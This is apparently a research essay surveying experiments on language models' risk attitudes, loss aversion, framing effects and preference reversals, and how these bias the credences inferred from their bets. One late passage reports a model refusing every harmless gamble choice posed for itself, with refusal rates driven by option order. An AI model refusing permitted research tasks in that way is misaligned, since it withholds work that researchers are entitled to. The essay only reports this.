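The early results describe models that developers have since replaced. Binz and Schulz, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), treated a language model as a participant in psychology experiments, and later studies of risk took the same approach. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), had GPT make budget decisions in four domains, including risk. Its choices were more consistent with maximizing some utility function than those of people in a parallel experiment, but the degree of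 consistency depended on how the question was worded. Such consistency does not imply risk neutrality, since the square-root agent is perfectly consistent but risk averse.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, gave lists of choices to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Like people, the models were generally risk averse and loss averse and gave small probabilities too much weight, but the degree varied widely between models. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, concluded that models behaved neither entirely like people nor entirely like the rational agent of economics. Most of the models also behaved inconsistently across settings, so even with stated chances, one number per model was a poor summary.

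### How loss averse are recent models?

The usual human benchmark for lambda is about 2, but it is disputed. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites three analyses of human data: one with a mean of 1.96 across 150 studies, one with 1.31 across 17 studies, and a reanalysis of the first that found only 1.07 for gambles with equal gains and losses. A lambda near 1 therefore doesn't clearly set a model apart from people.

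*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 747 people with four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices between a sure amount and an even-odds gamble. Loss aversion fell across the generations, and GPT-4.1 weighed losses less than equal gains, while the estimated curvature did not differ significantly. GPT-4.1 still gambled about as often as people did. How often a participant gambles is not a measure of loss aversion, because it also depends on how erratically the participant chooses and on any general pull toward gambles.

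Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested nine chat models. Each model had 30 simulated participants, who made 90 choices with amounts between 20 pence and 12 pounds. A third of the choices were mixed gambles against a sure zero, and the rest involved only gains or only losses. The table gives the exponents and lambda that Marks and Vollberg fitted to the mixed gambles. The next column, calculated from those values, gives the gain at which an even chance of losing 5 pounds becomes acceptable. The last column is the share of all choices that prospect theory predicted correctly.

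| Model | α, gains | α, losses | λ | Gain needed against a £5 loss | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.967 | 0.911 | 1.192 | £5.46 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.338 | 0.336 | 1.044 | £5.63 | 92% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.917 | 0.892 | 1.080 | £5.20 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.222 | 0.220 | 1.027 | £5.56 | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.441 | 0.306 | 1.585 | £8.68 | 62% |
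| GPT-4o mini | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.880 | £2.48 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.631 | 1.075 | £5.33 | 94% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.387 | 0.383 | 1.046 | £5.52 | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.512 | 0.503 | 1.028 | £5.13 | 95% |

The estimates of lambda, the loss-aversion parameter, range from 0.88 to 1.59, but both extremes come from models whose choices prospect theory fits poorly. Llama 4 Maverick rarely took the gamble even when it had the higher expected value, and GPT-4o mini took it more than half the time when it had the lower one. The fitted values for the other seven models imply that they would accept an even chance of losing £5 only if they could win at least some amount between £5.13 and £5.63, depending on the model. The median values for the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment would give £12.57, leaving out probability weighting. If the seven models could win or lose £5 by betting on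 an event, their fitted values imply that they would bet once the event's probability passed a threshold between 0.50 and 0.52.

Lambda alone is a poor way to compare models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a higher lambda than Gemini 3 Flash but needs a smaller gain to accept a gamble, because their exponents differ. Even the small excess over 5 pounds may not be loss aversion. When the gamble and the sure option had equal expected values, eight of the nine models usually took the sure option. An agent that maximizes expected value and breaks ties in favor of the sure option looks slightly loss averse in a mixed gamble. In a second experiment, with stock trades, the models' choices were mostly so regular that any lambda slightly above 1 would fit them, and Marks and Vollberg decline to interpret those estimates. *Sparks of Rationality* also reports a lambda of about 1 for versions of Qwen3 that reason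 before answering.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) report a higher figure in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5 (32B) 56 choices between a gamble and a sure payoff, 100 times each, and estimated exponents of 1.06 for gains and 0.93 for losses, with a lambda of 1.54. They take this to mean that a gain must be about 1.5 times as large as a loss to balance it. But with unequal exponents, that is true only for stakes near one unit, and the experiment used amounts between 20 and 200. By the fitted formula, including its probability weights, a gain of about 83 is enough to balance a loss of 100, so the model is not loss averse at that size.

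The estimate also depended on the prompt. Lambda was 0.80 both when the model played a man called Joseph and when it played a woman called Kelly. The fit was weaker for gambles with losses (an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.87 for gains), so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a researcher who measures lambda with one persona cannot assume it will be the same when offering bets to another.

### Why estimates of risk aversion disagree

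Buchanan and Foster found all twelve of their models risk averse when choosing between portfolios, but other studies find recent models close to risk neutral. The results differ partly because the studies tested different generations of models. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, the average certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of 20 tokens was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1's figure implies a utility exponent of 0.71, while GPT-5.6's is risk neutral on a ladder with steps of one token.

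Older models could already calculate an expected value. Two language-model judges examined 13,538 answers in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Most of the models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and it was rarely wrong, but the older ones more often chose according to the story in the prompt instead. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The models' explanations fit their choices well, though they may not match the real causes.

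*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend in earlier models. On six classic questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once, Claude 3 Haiku three times and Claude 3 Opus four times. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the larger models more like people. The newest models in their study date from 2024, so the trend could have reversed since then. The questions also differ. Bini and colleagues took theirs from famous psychology papers, which the models' training data probably covered, whereas a choice between 9 tokens and a coin flip for 20 is easy to settle by arithmetic.

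Reasoning matters because it gives a model room to do that arithmetic. Early GPT models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* were closer to risk neutral when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking or showed all eleven offers together. Buchanan and Foster's models, by contrast, had to answer with a single letter.

Some studies measure how a model expects other people to choose, rather than how it would choose for itself. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of real survey respondents from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and had the models answer in their place. Both models were more risk averse than the 1,307 respondents, though o1-mini came closer. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the gap was wider with prompts in Chinese than in English. Either the models overestimated people's caution, or the prompt, which told them to weigh expected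 income against "potential risks", made them cautious.

A model can value a gamble much less when it chooses for a human than when it chooses for itself. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Kimi K3 valued a gamble worth 10 tokens on average at 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for a human. Claude Opus 5's values were 9.10 and 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble at 9.50 in both cases.

### Stakes and functional form

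We can test whether an agent's utility function has the form x^α by multiplying all payoffs by a million. If the function has this form, the agent should give up the same percentage of the expected payoff to avoid the risk. For example, if a gamble is equally likely to pay 50% or 150% of some amount, the square-root agent (α = 1/2) gives up 6.7% whether the amount is ten dollars or ten million.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* includes this test. As the sums grew from ten dollars to ten million, the percentage rose from about 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3 (8B) and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. Two studies could therefore report different exponents for the same model just because one used small sums and the other used large ones.

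For Opus 5, the relative risk aversion ρ that fits these percentages rises from about 0.4 to about 1.1. If ρ is 1 or more, the standard formula makes a payoff of zero infinitely bad, so an agent that followed it would never risk getting nothing. A researcher applying such an estimate to a bet on an event must either use a bet that pays something even when it loses or choose another formula.

### A famous game with a familiar answer

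In the St. Petersburg game, a model can look risk averse without having a stable risk attitude. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite, but people offer only small sums to play. The square-root agent would pay 5.83 dollars.

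In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a gamble. The median price was 10 dollars at temperature 0.7 and 20 dollars at temperature 0, and only two or three models gave an infinite price. Read as a certainty equivalent, a price of 10 dollars implies a power utility function with an exponent of about 0.78, which is mild risk aversion.

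Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected payoff to 21 dollars. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models priced this version at its expected value, as a risk-neutral agent would. The limit only removes the largest prizes, so nobody who prefers more money to less should pay more for the shorter game. The square-root agent, for example, would pay about a cent less. At least twelve models did offer more, since half of the 28 had offered 10 dollars or less for the original and all but two offered 21 dollars for the shorter game.

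No utility function that increases with money can explain both prices. The models may have recognized the original game and repeated the kind of answer people give. Or they may have given a number that sounded reasonable because an infinite expected value is useless as a price. Huang and colleagues do not determine which. In either case, a researcher could not use the low price for the original game as a measurement to correct other bets.

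### When an average is too unstable to correct a bet

Suppose a model is indifferent between a sure m points and a bet that gives x points if E occurs and nothing otherwise. If its exponent is α, its credence in E is (m/x)^α. An error in α therefore causes an error in the inferred credence, and the relative error is largest for unlikely events. If a researcher knows only that α is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the bet gives 100 points, a sure equivalent of 36 points implies a credence between 0.49 and 0.60, while one of 4 points implies a credence between 0.11 and 0.20.

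The range has to include variation between prompts as well as statistical error within one prompt. For Opus 5, changing whether the offers appeared together or separately moved the certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, and changing the order of the options moved it by 0.95. A drop in the certainty equivalent from 9.5 to 8 tokens would lower the exponent from 0.93 to 0.76. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, no such change moved the certainty equivalent by more than 0.2 tokens. The figures in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* therefore show that Opus 5 is less stable than the other models, although the paper's text describes it as more stable.

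That kind of stability is not enough if the stakes change, as Gemini 3.8 Flash shows. Suppose a model's ρ is 0.4 for small sums and 1.1 for millions, and it is indifferent between a sure $10 million and a bet that pays $15 million if E occurs and $5 million if not. The linear reading of its credence in E is 0.50. Correcting this with the small-stakes ρ gives 0.55, but the true credence is 0.64, so the correction removes only about a third of the error.

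An average parameter is therefore too unstable to use if the two ends of its range give credences that support different conclusions about what the model believes. It is also unusable if the fitted formula predicts the model's choices poorly, as with Llama 4 Maverick. A researcher can narrow the range by measuring the parameter with the same payoffs, beneficiary, persona and layout as the bet.

Some models do not give enough answers even for that. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time when it had to choose for itself between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with no further consequences. It also refused up to a third of the time on some gambles presented without context. The order of the options strongly affected its refusals. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

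## How wording and response format change the risks a model takes

A model's measured risk attitude can be used to correct the probabilities read from its bets only if the model would take the same risks under a different wording. People often take different risks when the wording changes. In an experiment that Bini and colleagues recount, Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups different questions. One group imagined having received $1,000 and chose between $500 more for sure and an even chance of $1,000 more. Most took the sure $500. The other group imagined having received $2,000 and chose between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most gambled. In both questions, the sure option leaves people with $1,500 and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000, so no single utility function over final amounts fits both majority choices.

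The same pattern would distort a credence inferred from a bet. Consider a variant of the square-root agent that values changes from its starting point, so that a gain of x points is worth √x and a loss of x is worth −√x. Its credence in E is 0.60. If it starts with nothing, it values a bet that pays 100 points if E occurs the same as a sure 36 points. If it starts with 100 points and loses them all unless E occurs, the bet is worth −0.4·10 = −4, the same as a sure loss of 16, which would leave it with 84 points. An observer who applies the square-root correction to both final amounts infers a credence of 0.60 from the first bet and 0.92 from the second. A separate correction for loss wording would solve this if every loss wording had the same effect, but in experiments with language models the effect varies and sometimes reverses.

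### Saved or lost: six models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices from models that answered without reasoning first. The four scenarios put different things at risk: 600 people in an outbreak, a $600,000 fund, 600 pieces of equipment and 600 hectares of forest. The safe option keeps a third for certain, and the risky option keeps everything or nothing. Two scenarios give a one-in-three chance of success, which makes the expected outcomes equal, and two give only a range of 10% to 50%. Each scenario has a gain wording and a loss wording, so the safe program in the outbreak is described as either saving 200 people or letting 400 die.

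In some runs, the model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards before choosing. The cards gave information about the options, such as cost, reliability and the worst case. The table shows the share of safe choices without cards and the percentage-point gap between the two wordings at each card limit.

| Model | Safe choices, gain / loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
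|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble when it thinks the chance of success is more than one in three. An observer who assumed risk neutrality would conclude that Llama 4 Maverick was pessimistic about the gamble under gain wording and optimistic under loss wording. But in half of the scenarios, the prompt gave the exact chance. In the other half, it gave only a range, so the wording could also have changed the model's estimate.

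The smaller gaps with cards are weak evidence that more information makes models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards count against the gamble, so they push a model toward the safe option under either wording. Under gain wording, the models were already choosing that option nearly every time, so the rate had little room to rise. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, loss wording lowered the log-odds of a safe choice by about 2.1 both without cards and with four, even though the gap shrank from 27 to 7 percentage points. The prompt format also changed between zero and two cards.

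Without cards, the size of the gap varied between paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With cards, nearly all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario that mentions 400 deaths.

Counting choices can also hide an effect of wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examines Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option along with its choice. In one scenario, Jev chose the sure option in all 500 runs with gain wording and in 485 of 500 with loss wording. Although its choices barely changed, the loss wording raised the probability it gave the risky option by 34 percentage points on average. In an edited version of the scenario, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points.

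### The same odds in different stories

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) presented models with the same three options in different scenarios. Each prompt offered 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, so every option had an expected payoff of 0.5. The points stood for market share, career progress, a lead in a championship game, or control of territory or trade. Gain versions of the prompts described an opportunity, and loss versions described a threat. GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning) answered each version 25 times.

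| Story | Safe choices, gain version | Safe choices, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Company merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

All five models took more risks in the losing version of the sports championship story and fewer in the losing version of the career story. Payne writes in the abstract that military stories produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but the championship story has the largest effect by a wide margin. The two models that reasoned at length were no less sensitive to the stories than the other three.

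Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same odds in mathematical notation, with no story. In 396 of 400 answers, the models answered that they were indifferent, and when they had to choose, they always took the certain 0.5 points. Payne concludes that the framing effect comes from the language of the stories. The experiment cannot establish that, because the notation included the line V(Δ) = Δ and asked for the action with the highest expected V, which amounted to an instruction to be risk neutral. It shows that the models can apply a given utility function and that they break ties in favor of certainty, as most of Marks and Vollberg's models did.

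### Reasoning and conversational models

In the broadest comparison of models, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States choices based on three pairs of gambles. One option is a guaranteed 3,500, and each of the others pays nothing if it fails.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
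| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared with losses in place of gains. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options, whether the prompt stated the chances or listed past payoffs, and whether it asked for a letter alone, a letter with a one-sentence explanation, or a letter with a brief mathematical explanation. This made 324 questions per model, and they asked each question ten times.

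They then correlated each model's choice shares with the choices of an agent that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for the conversational ones (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). For people it was 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Neither group of models chose much like people, and even the closest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's choices.

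A correlation of 1 does not establish risk neutrality. If utility has the form x^α, an agent makes the expected-value choice in all three pairs whenever α is between about 0.73 and 1.24. If such an agent is indifferent between 36 points for certain and 100 points only if E occurs, its credence in E could be anything from 0.28 to 0.47. The fitted parameters do not establish a model's risk attitude either. Ge and colleagues report an exponent of 0.87 for GPT-5.1 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which does not contain the estimate. They advise caution about such parameters, which are too unreliable for correcting a probability inferred from a bet.

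The reasoning models were almost insensitive to order and to whether the outcomes were gains or losses, whereas the conversational models were highly sensitive to both. The result for losses is harder to interpret because turning a gain into a loss changes the payoffs as well as the wording. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses, as an expected-value maximizer would. A sufficiently risk-averse agent would take the sure amount in both versions of the second pair and count as inconsistent, even though one utility function explains both choices.

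Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to choosing by expected value, but it moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further away. Asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. More than half of the reasoning models barely changed. Ge and colleagues asked for a letter "plus" an explanation without controlling which came first, so the effect may come from the request itself as much as from any reasoning.

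When the prompt listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of stating its chances, every leading model moved away from expected-value choice. The shift was moderate for the leading reasoning models, and large for both the leading conversational models and the smaller open reasoning models.

This matters for bets on real events because nobody states their chances. The model has to estimate them from evidence, which is closer to reading a history. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) explains that people tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn from experience but, according to prospect theory, too much when they read a description. If a model did the same, a correction measured with stated chances would move its inferred credence in a rare event in the wrong direction.

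However, Ge and colleagues' gap reflects more than how models treat a known chance. If the draws are independent, the option with the lower expected value in the first pair has the higher average in almost half of all 100-payoff histories. A model that followed such a history would seem to depart from expected value, although it had only formed a different estimate.

### Does training in mathematics cause the split?

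Ge and colleagues also compared open models from the same family. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. They found the same contrast between the ordinary and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B, and concluded that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor. In checkpoints of the Olmo models, the contrast appeared at the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The later stages made no systematic difference.

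The pattern is consistent, but the Olmo pair complicates the explanation. According to the paper's appendix, the developers started fine-tuning the ordinary 7B model from the thinking model's first checkpoint, so the ordinary model had already received the reasoning training. This suggests that the pattern depends on whether a model works through the numbers before it answers, and that later training can remove this habit.

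Wording can change the advice even reasoning models give when the probabilities don't determine the right choice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice in 240 medical, financial, career and legal scenarios. One version of each scenario gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and the other gave the chance of not succeeding, 40%. The advice changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason, changed their advice about a third of the time. In a follow-up with three models, repeating the same wording changed the advice in only 7% of comparisons.

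These results fit together if wording influences a model more when it cannot choose by comparing expected payoffs. One option had a higher expected payoff in each of Ge and colleagues' pairs, so a model could calculate which to choose. Payne's options had equal expected payoffs, and most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios did not say how much each outcome was worth.

To find a model's certainty equivalent, an observer has to offer choices near a tie, where wording has the most influence. But even a large effect at an exact tie can mean only a small error in the inferred credence. A model that takes the gamble over a sure 50 points under one wording and refuses it under another might refuse under the first wording at 51 points and accept under the second at 49. Neither Payne nor Chandramouli and Gernand varied the sure amount, so their results do not show how far wording moves the point of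 indifference.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

A model's ranking of two gambles can also reverse when it is asked to price them instead of choosing between them. For example, an 80% chance of 10 points and a 20% chance of 40 points are both worth 8 points on average. In experiments that began in the 1970s, people often chose the safer gamble but set a higher selling price for the riskier one, a pattern economists call preference reversal.

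A preregistered experiment with 25,920 calls found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of a safer and a riskier gamble, and separate conversations for the choice and for each price. If s is the share of choices that favor the safer gamble and q is the share of price comparisons that do, then a randomly drawn choice and price comparison disagree with probability

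s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q

Choices and prices disagreed in an average of 48% of comparisons at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest. Noise alone produces some disagreement. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time and independently prices it higher 80% of the time, its choices and prices will disagree 32% of the time. But noise of that kind would produce both types of disagreement equally often. At the highest settings, the models chose the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher in 25% of comparisons, and did the opposite in 5%. They therefore favored the safer gamble about 20 percentage points more often when choosing than when pricing. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles in general.

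*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stable preference can still produce a gap between s and q if choices and prices are noisy to different degrees. The paper also gives a sharper test for a single agent. If the agent's preference is stable and its errors are symmetric, s and q must lie on the same side of one half. Shares of 0.55 and 0.95 pass this test, while 0.60 and 0.40 fail. Studies of people usually have to pool many individuals, which weakens the test, but a researcher can put the same question to one model hundreds of times. The averages from the four-model experiment do not show how many pairs fail.

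Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related inconsistency among the prices that models give. They asked models how much a person would pay for each of two items, and what payment would make the person indifferent to exchanging one for the other. The payment should equal the difference between the two prices, but no single utility function could reproduce the models' answers.

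A credence inferred from prices may therefore differ from one inferred from choices. Suppose a model sets a price of 45 points on a bet that pays 100 if E occurs, but in direct choices gives up the bet for any sure payment above 30. Under square-root utility, the price implies a credence of 0.67 and the choices imply 0.55. If the reversals carry over to events, prices will make unlikely events with large prizes look more probable than choices do.

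### Unstable preferences or a sensible reading?

Some of these effects may be reasonable responses to what the wording implies. "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, so a reader may take it to mean at least 200. Payne cites the psychologist David Mandel, who found that the classic framing effect in people largely disappears once researchers account for how people interpret such numbers. Chandramouli and Gernand likewise note that the two versions of their outbreak scenario may not be exact complements.

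Payne's championship story also changes what the points are worth. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, so a certain half-point lead could win the title. In the loss version, the team trails by 15, and half a point is useless. GPT-4o explained its gamble there as the only realistic chance of a comeback. A coach with stable preferences could take the certain half point in the first version and gamble in the second.

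This explanation accounts for less of the other evidence. A 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding describe the same odds. Mentioning failure might hint at worry, which a good adviser would pick up, but the order of two options carries no such hint, and neither does a request for a price. It would also be odd for a sensible interpretation to reverse after a light edit, as Jev's did, unless the edit changed the meaning.

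When Zhang and colleagues stated both chances in a common format, changes of advice fell from 34% to 7%, about the rate seen when the same prompt is repeated. An instruction to work out both chances and rely on them reduced the changes only to 23%. Stating both chances supplies missing information but also removes most of the difference in wording, so the drop to 7% doesn't show which of the two caused the changes. A better test would give the full outcome in both versions and change only the emphasis, for example by comparing "200 live and the other 400 die" with "400 die and the other 200 live". If advice still differs between the versions, missing information did not cause the difference.

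Rewriting the prompt can help if its wording implies something the researcher didn't intend, but if the model's preference is itself unstable, rewriting only selects one of several answers.

### A test that crosses wording, order and response format

1. Fix the final payoffs. The bet leaves the model with 100 points or nothing, and the alternative leaves it with a sure m points. The gain wording starts the model at zero and the loss wording starts it at 100. Both state every outcome in full.

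2. Combine two wordings, two orders and three response formats (an immediate letter, a letter after reasoning, and a price), which makes twelve versions. In the price format, vary which outcome of the bet comes first. Run each version in a fresh conversation.

3. Vary m widely in the choice versions and find where the model takes the bet half the time, using the mirror correction for position. In the price versions, take the median price, converted to a final number of points.

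4. Begin with stated chances, such as 20%, 50% and 80%. Differences between versions then cannot come from different beliefs about an event. Repeat the stated chances as histories of past payoffs, and only then offer bets on E.

5. Apply O'Donoghue and colleagues' test. For each m, compare how often the model chooses the sure amount with how often its price for the bet is below m. The two shares should fall on the same side of one half.

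6. Repeat everything with several topics and paraphrases, including one that avoids calling the decision a bet, since Smolin and Wilder's weaker models needed a higher inferred belief to act on a bet.

7. Convert each indifference point into a credence and report the whole range. For an agent with square-root utility, points between 34 and 38 imply a credence between 0.58 and 0.62, which is precise enough for most purposes. Points between 20 and 60 imply anything from 0.45 to 0.77, and averaging them would hide the fact that the answer depends on the prompt.

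## Telling probability weighting from distorted belief

To convert an indifference point into a credence, a researcher has to know why the agent is indifferent there. Suppose an agent finds a bet that pays 100 points if a fair coin lands heads exactly as good as a sure 25 points. Its utility curve may be concave, like the square-root agent's. It may know that the chance is 50% but give it a decision weight of only 0.25. Or it may wrongly believe that heads comes up one time in four. Wakker (2004), in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, warns against confusing weighting with mistaken belief. An agent that gives a chance of 0.001 a decision weight of 0.01 may have judged the chance correctly and only overweighted it when deciding.

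### Two gambles that separate curvature from weighting

If utility has the form x^α, a price of 25 for a 50% chance of 100 means that 25^α = w(0.5)·100^α, where w is the weighting function. The weight w(0.5) is therefore 0.25^α. An exponent of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.50, which equals the probability and so implies no weighting, while an exponent of 1 gives a weight of 0.25. Every exponent in between also fits the price, with a weight between 0.25 and 0.50.

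More gambles of this kind don't help. For a chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, the certainty equivalent c satisfies

c/x = w(p)^(1/α)

The ratio of price to prize is the same for every prize, so changing the prize adds no information, and each new chance of winning adds another unknown weight. Doubling the utility exponent and squaring all the weights leaves every price unchanged. The square-root agent sets the same prices as an agent with linear utility that weights each chance by its square, 0.25 for 50% and 0.01 for 10%.

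This changes when the worse payoff is above zero. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the better of two gains x and y gets the weight w(p) and the worse one gets the rest:

V = w(p)·v(x) + (1 − w(p))·v(y)

The formula now adds two utilities, so squaring the weights and doubling the exponent no longer cancel out. For each gamble on the coin, the table shows the sure amount that each of three agents finds equally good.

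| Gamble | Square-root utility, no weighting | Linear utility, weight of 0.25 | Linear utility, credence of 0.25 in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on heads, 0 on tails | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 on heads, 25 on tails | 56.25 | 43.75 | 43.75 |
| 0 on heads, 100 on tails | 25 | 25 | 75 |

The gamble between 100 and 25 distinguishes utility curvature from probability weighting, but it can't show whether an agent is weighting probabilities or misjudging the coin. Moving the 100 points from heads to tails can, because an agent that thinks heads is unlikely must think tails is likely, and so would value the gamble more after the switch. However, an agent with incoherent credences of 0.25 in heads and 0.25 in tails would still look like one that weights probabilities.

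A price between 43.75 and 56.25 for the gamble between 100 and 25 indicates a mixture. For example, a price of 48.6 implies an exponent of 0.75 and a weight of 0.35. A price five points lower would suggest linear utility, so small shifts in the price matter. In the experiments on Claude Opus 5 described earlier, showing the offers together instead of separately moved a certainty equivalent by about 7% of the prize.

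One test for probability weighting works without knowing the utility curve. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, considers a person who is indifferent between 10,000 dollars for sure and a one-in-two chance of 30,000. Under expected utility, this person must also be indifferent between a one-in-two chance of 10,000 and a one-in-four chance of 30,000. If a one-in-six chance of 30,000 is enough to match the one-in-two chance of 10,000, the person does not weight chances linearly. However, the test does not detect weighting in an agent that uses the square of each chance as its weight, because squaring preserves equal ratios.

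The range of payoffs and chances also matters. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated noisy prices for 50 gambles, using either curvature alone or weighting alone, and checked whether statistical methods identified which one had generated them. When payoffs and chances varied widely, every method was right at least 95% of the time. When payoffs were limited to between 0.3 and 0.7 of the full range, cross-validation, which tests each explanation on data left out of the fit, correctly identified curvature 56% of the time. When chances were limited to between 32% and 42%, it correctly identified weighting 49% of the time.

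The gambles used by Ge and colleagues cannot separate curvature from weighting, since every option pays a single prize or nothing. For GPT-5.1 they report an exponent of 0.87 and a weighting parameter γ of 0.81, which means mild risk aversion and too much weight on small chances. For two Olmo-3 reasoning models they report an exponent of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16, which means risk seeking and too little weight on small chances. Both fits match the models' choices almost perfectly. With the Tversky-Kahneman weighting function, both sets of values also imply the same choices in all three pairs, but different beliefs. If an agent finds a sure 36 points as good as 100 points if E occurs, its credence in E is 0.41 under GPT-5.1's parameters and 0.29 under the Olmo models'. For the human participants, γ was 0.13 in one version of the formula and 0.79 in another that fitted about as well.

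### From a decision weight to a credence

Once a researcher has separate estimates of curvature and weighting, bets on events need one further step. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, predict such choices in two stages: a person first judges how probable the event is, and then treats that judgment as prospect theory says people treat a stated chance. With the Tversky-Kahneman function and a γ of 0.61, a credence of 0.10 therefore acts like 0.19. To undo this, a researcher can:

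1. Estimate α and w on stated chances, using gambles with two payoffs above zero.
2. Find the sure amount c that the agent finds as good as x points if E occurs and nothing otherwise. The decision weight of E is (c/x)^α.
3. Find the stated chance that has the same weight. That chance is the inferred credence.

Suppose the square-root agent also weighted chances in this way. It would give its credence of 0.60 a weight of 0.47 and value the 100-point bet at about 22 points. Reading that value linearly gives a credence of 0.22. Correcting for curvature gives 0.47, and then inverting the weighting gives 0.60, the agent's actual credence.

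Inverting the weighting curve also magnifies errors, because the curve is shallow in the middle. If the researcher knows only that the weight is between 0.37 and 0.47, the credence could be anything from 0.40 to 0.59.

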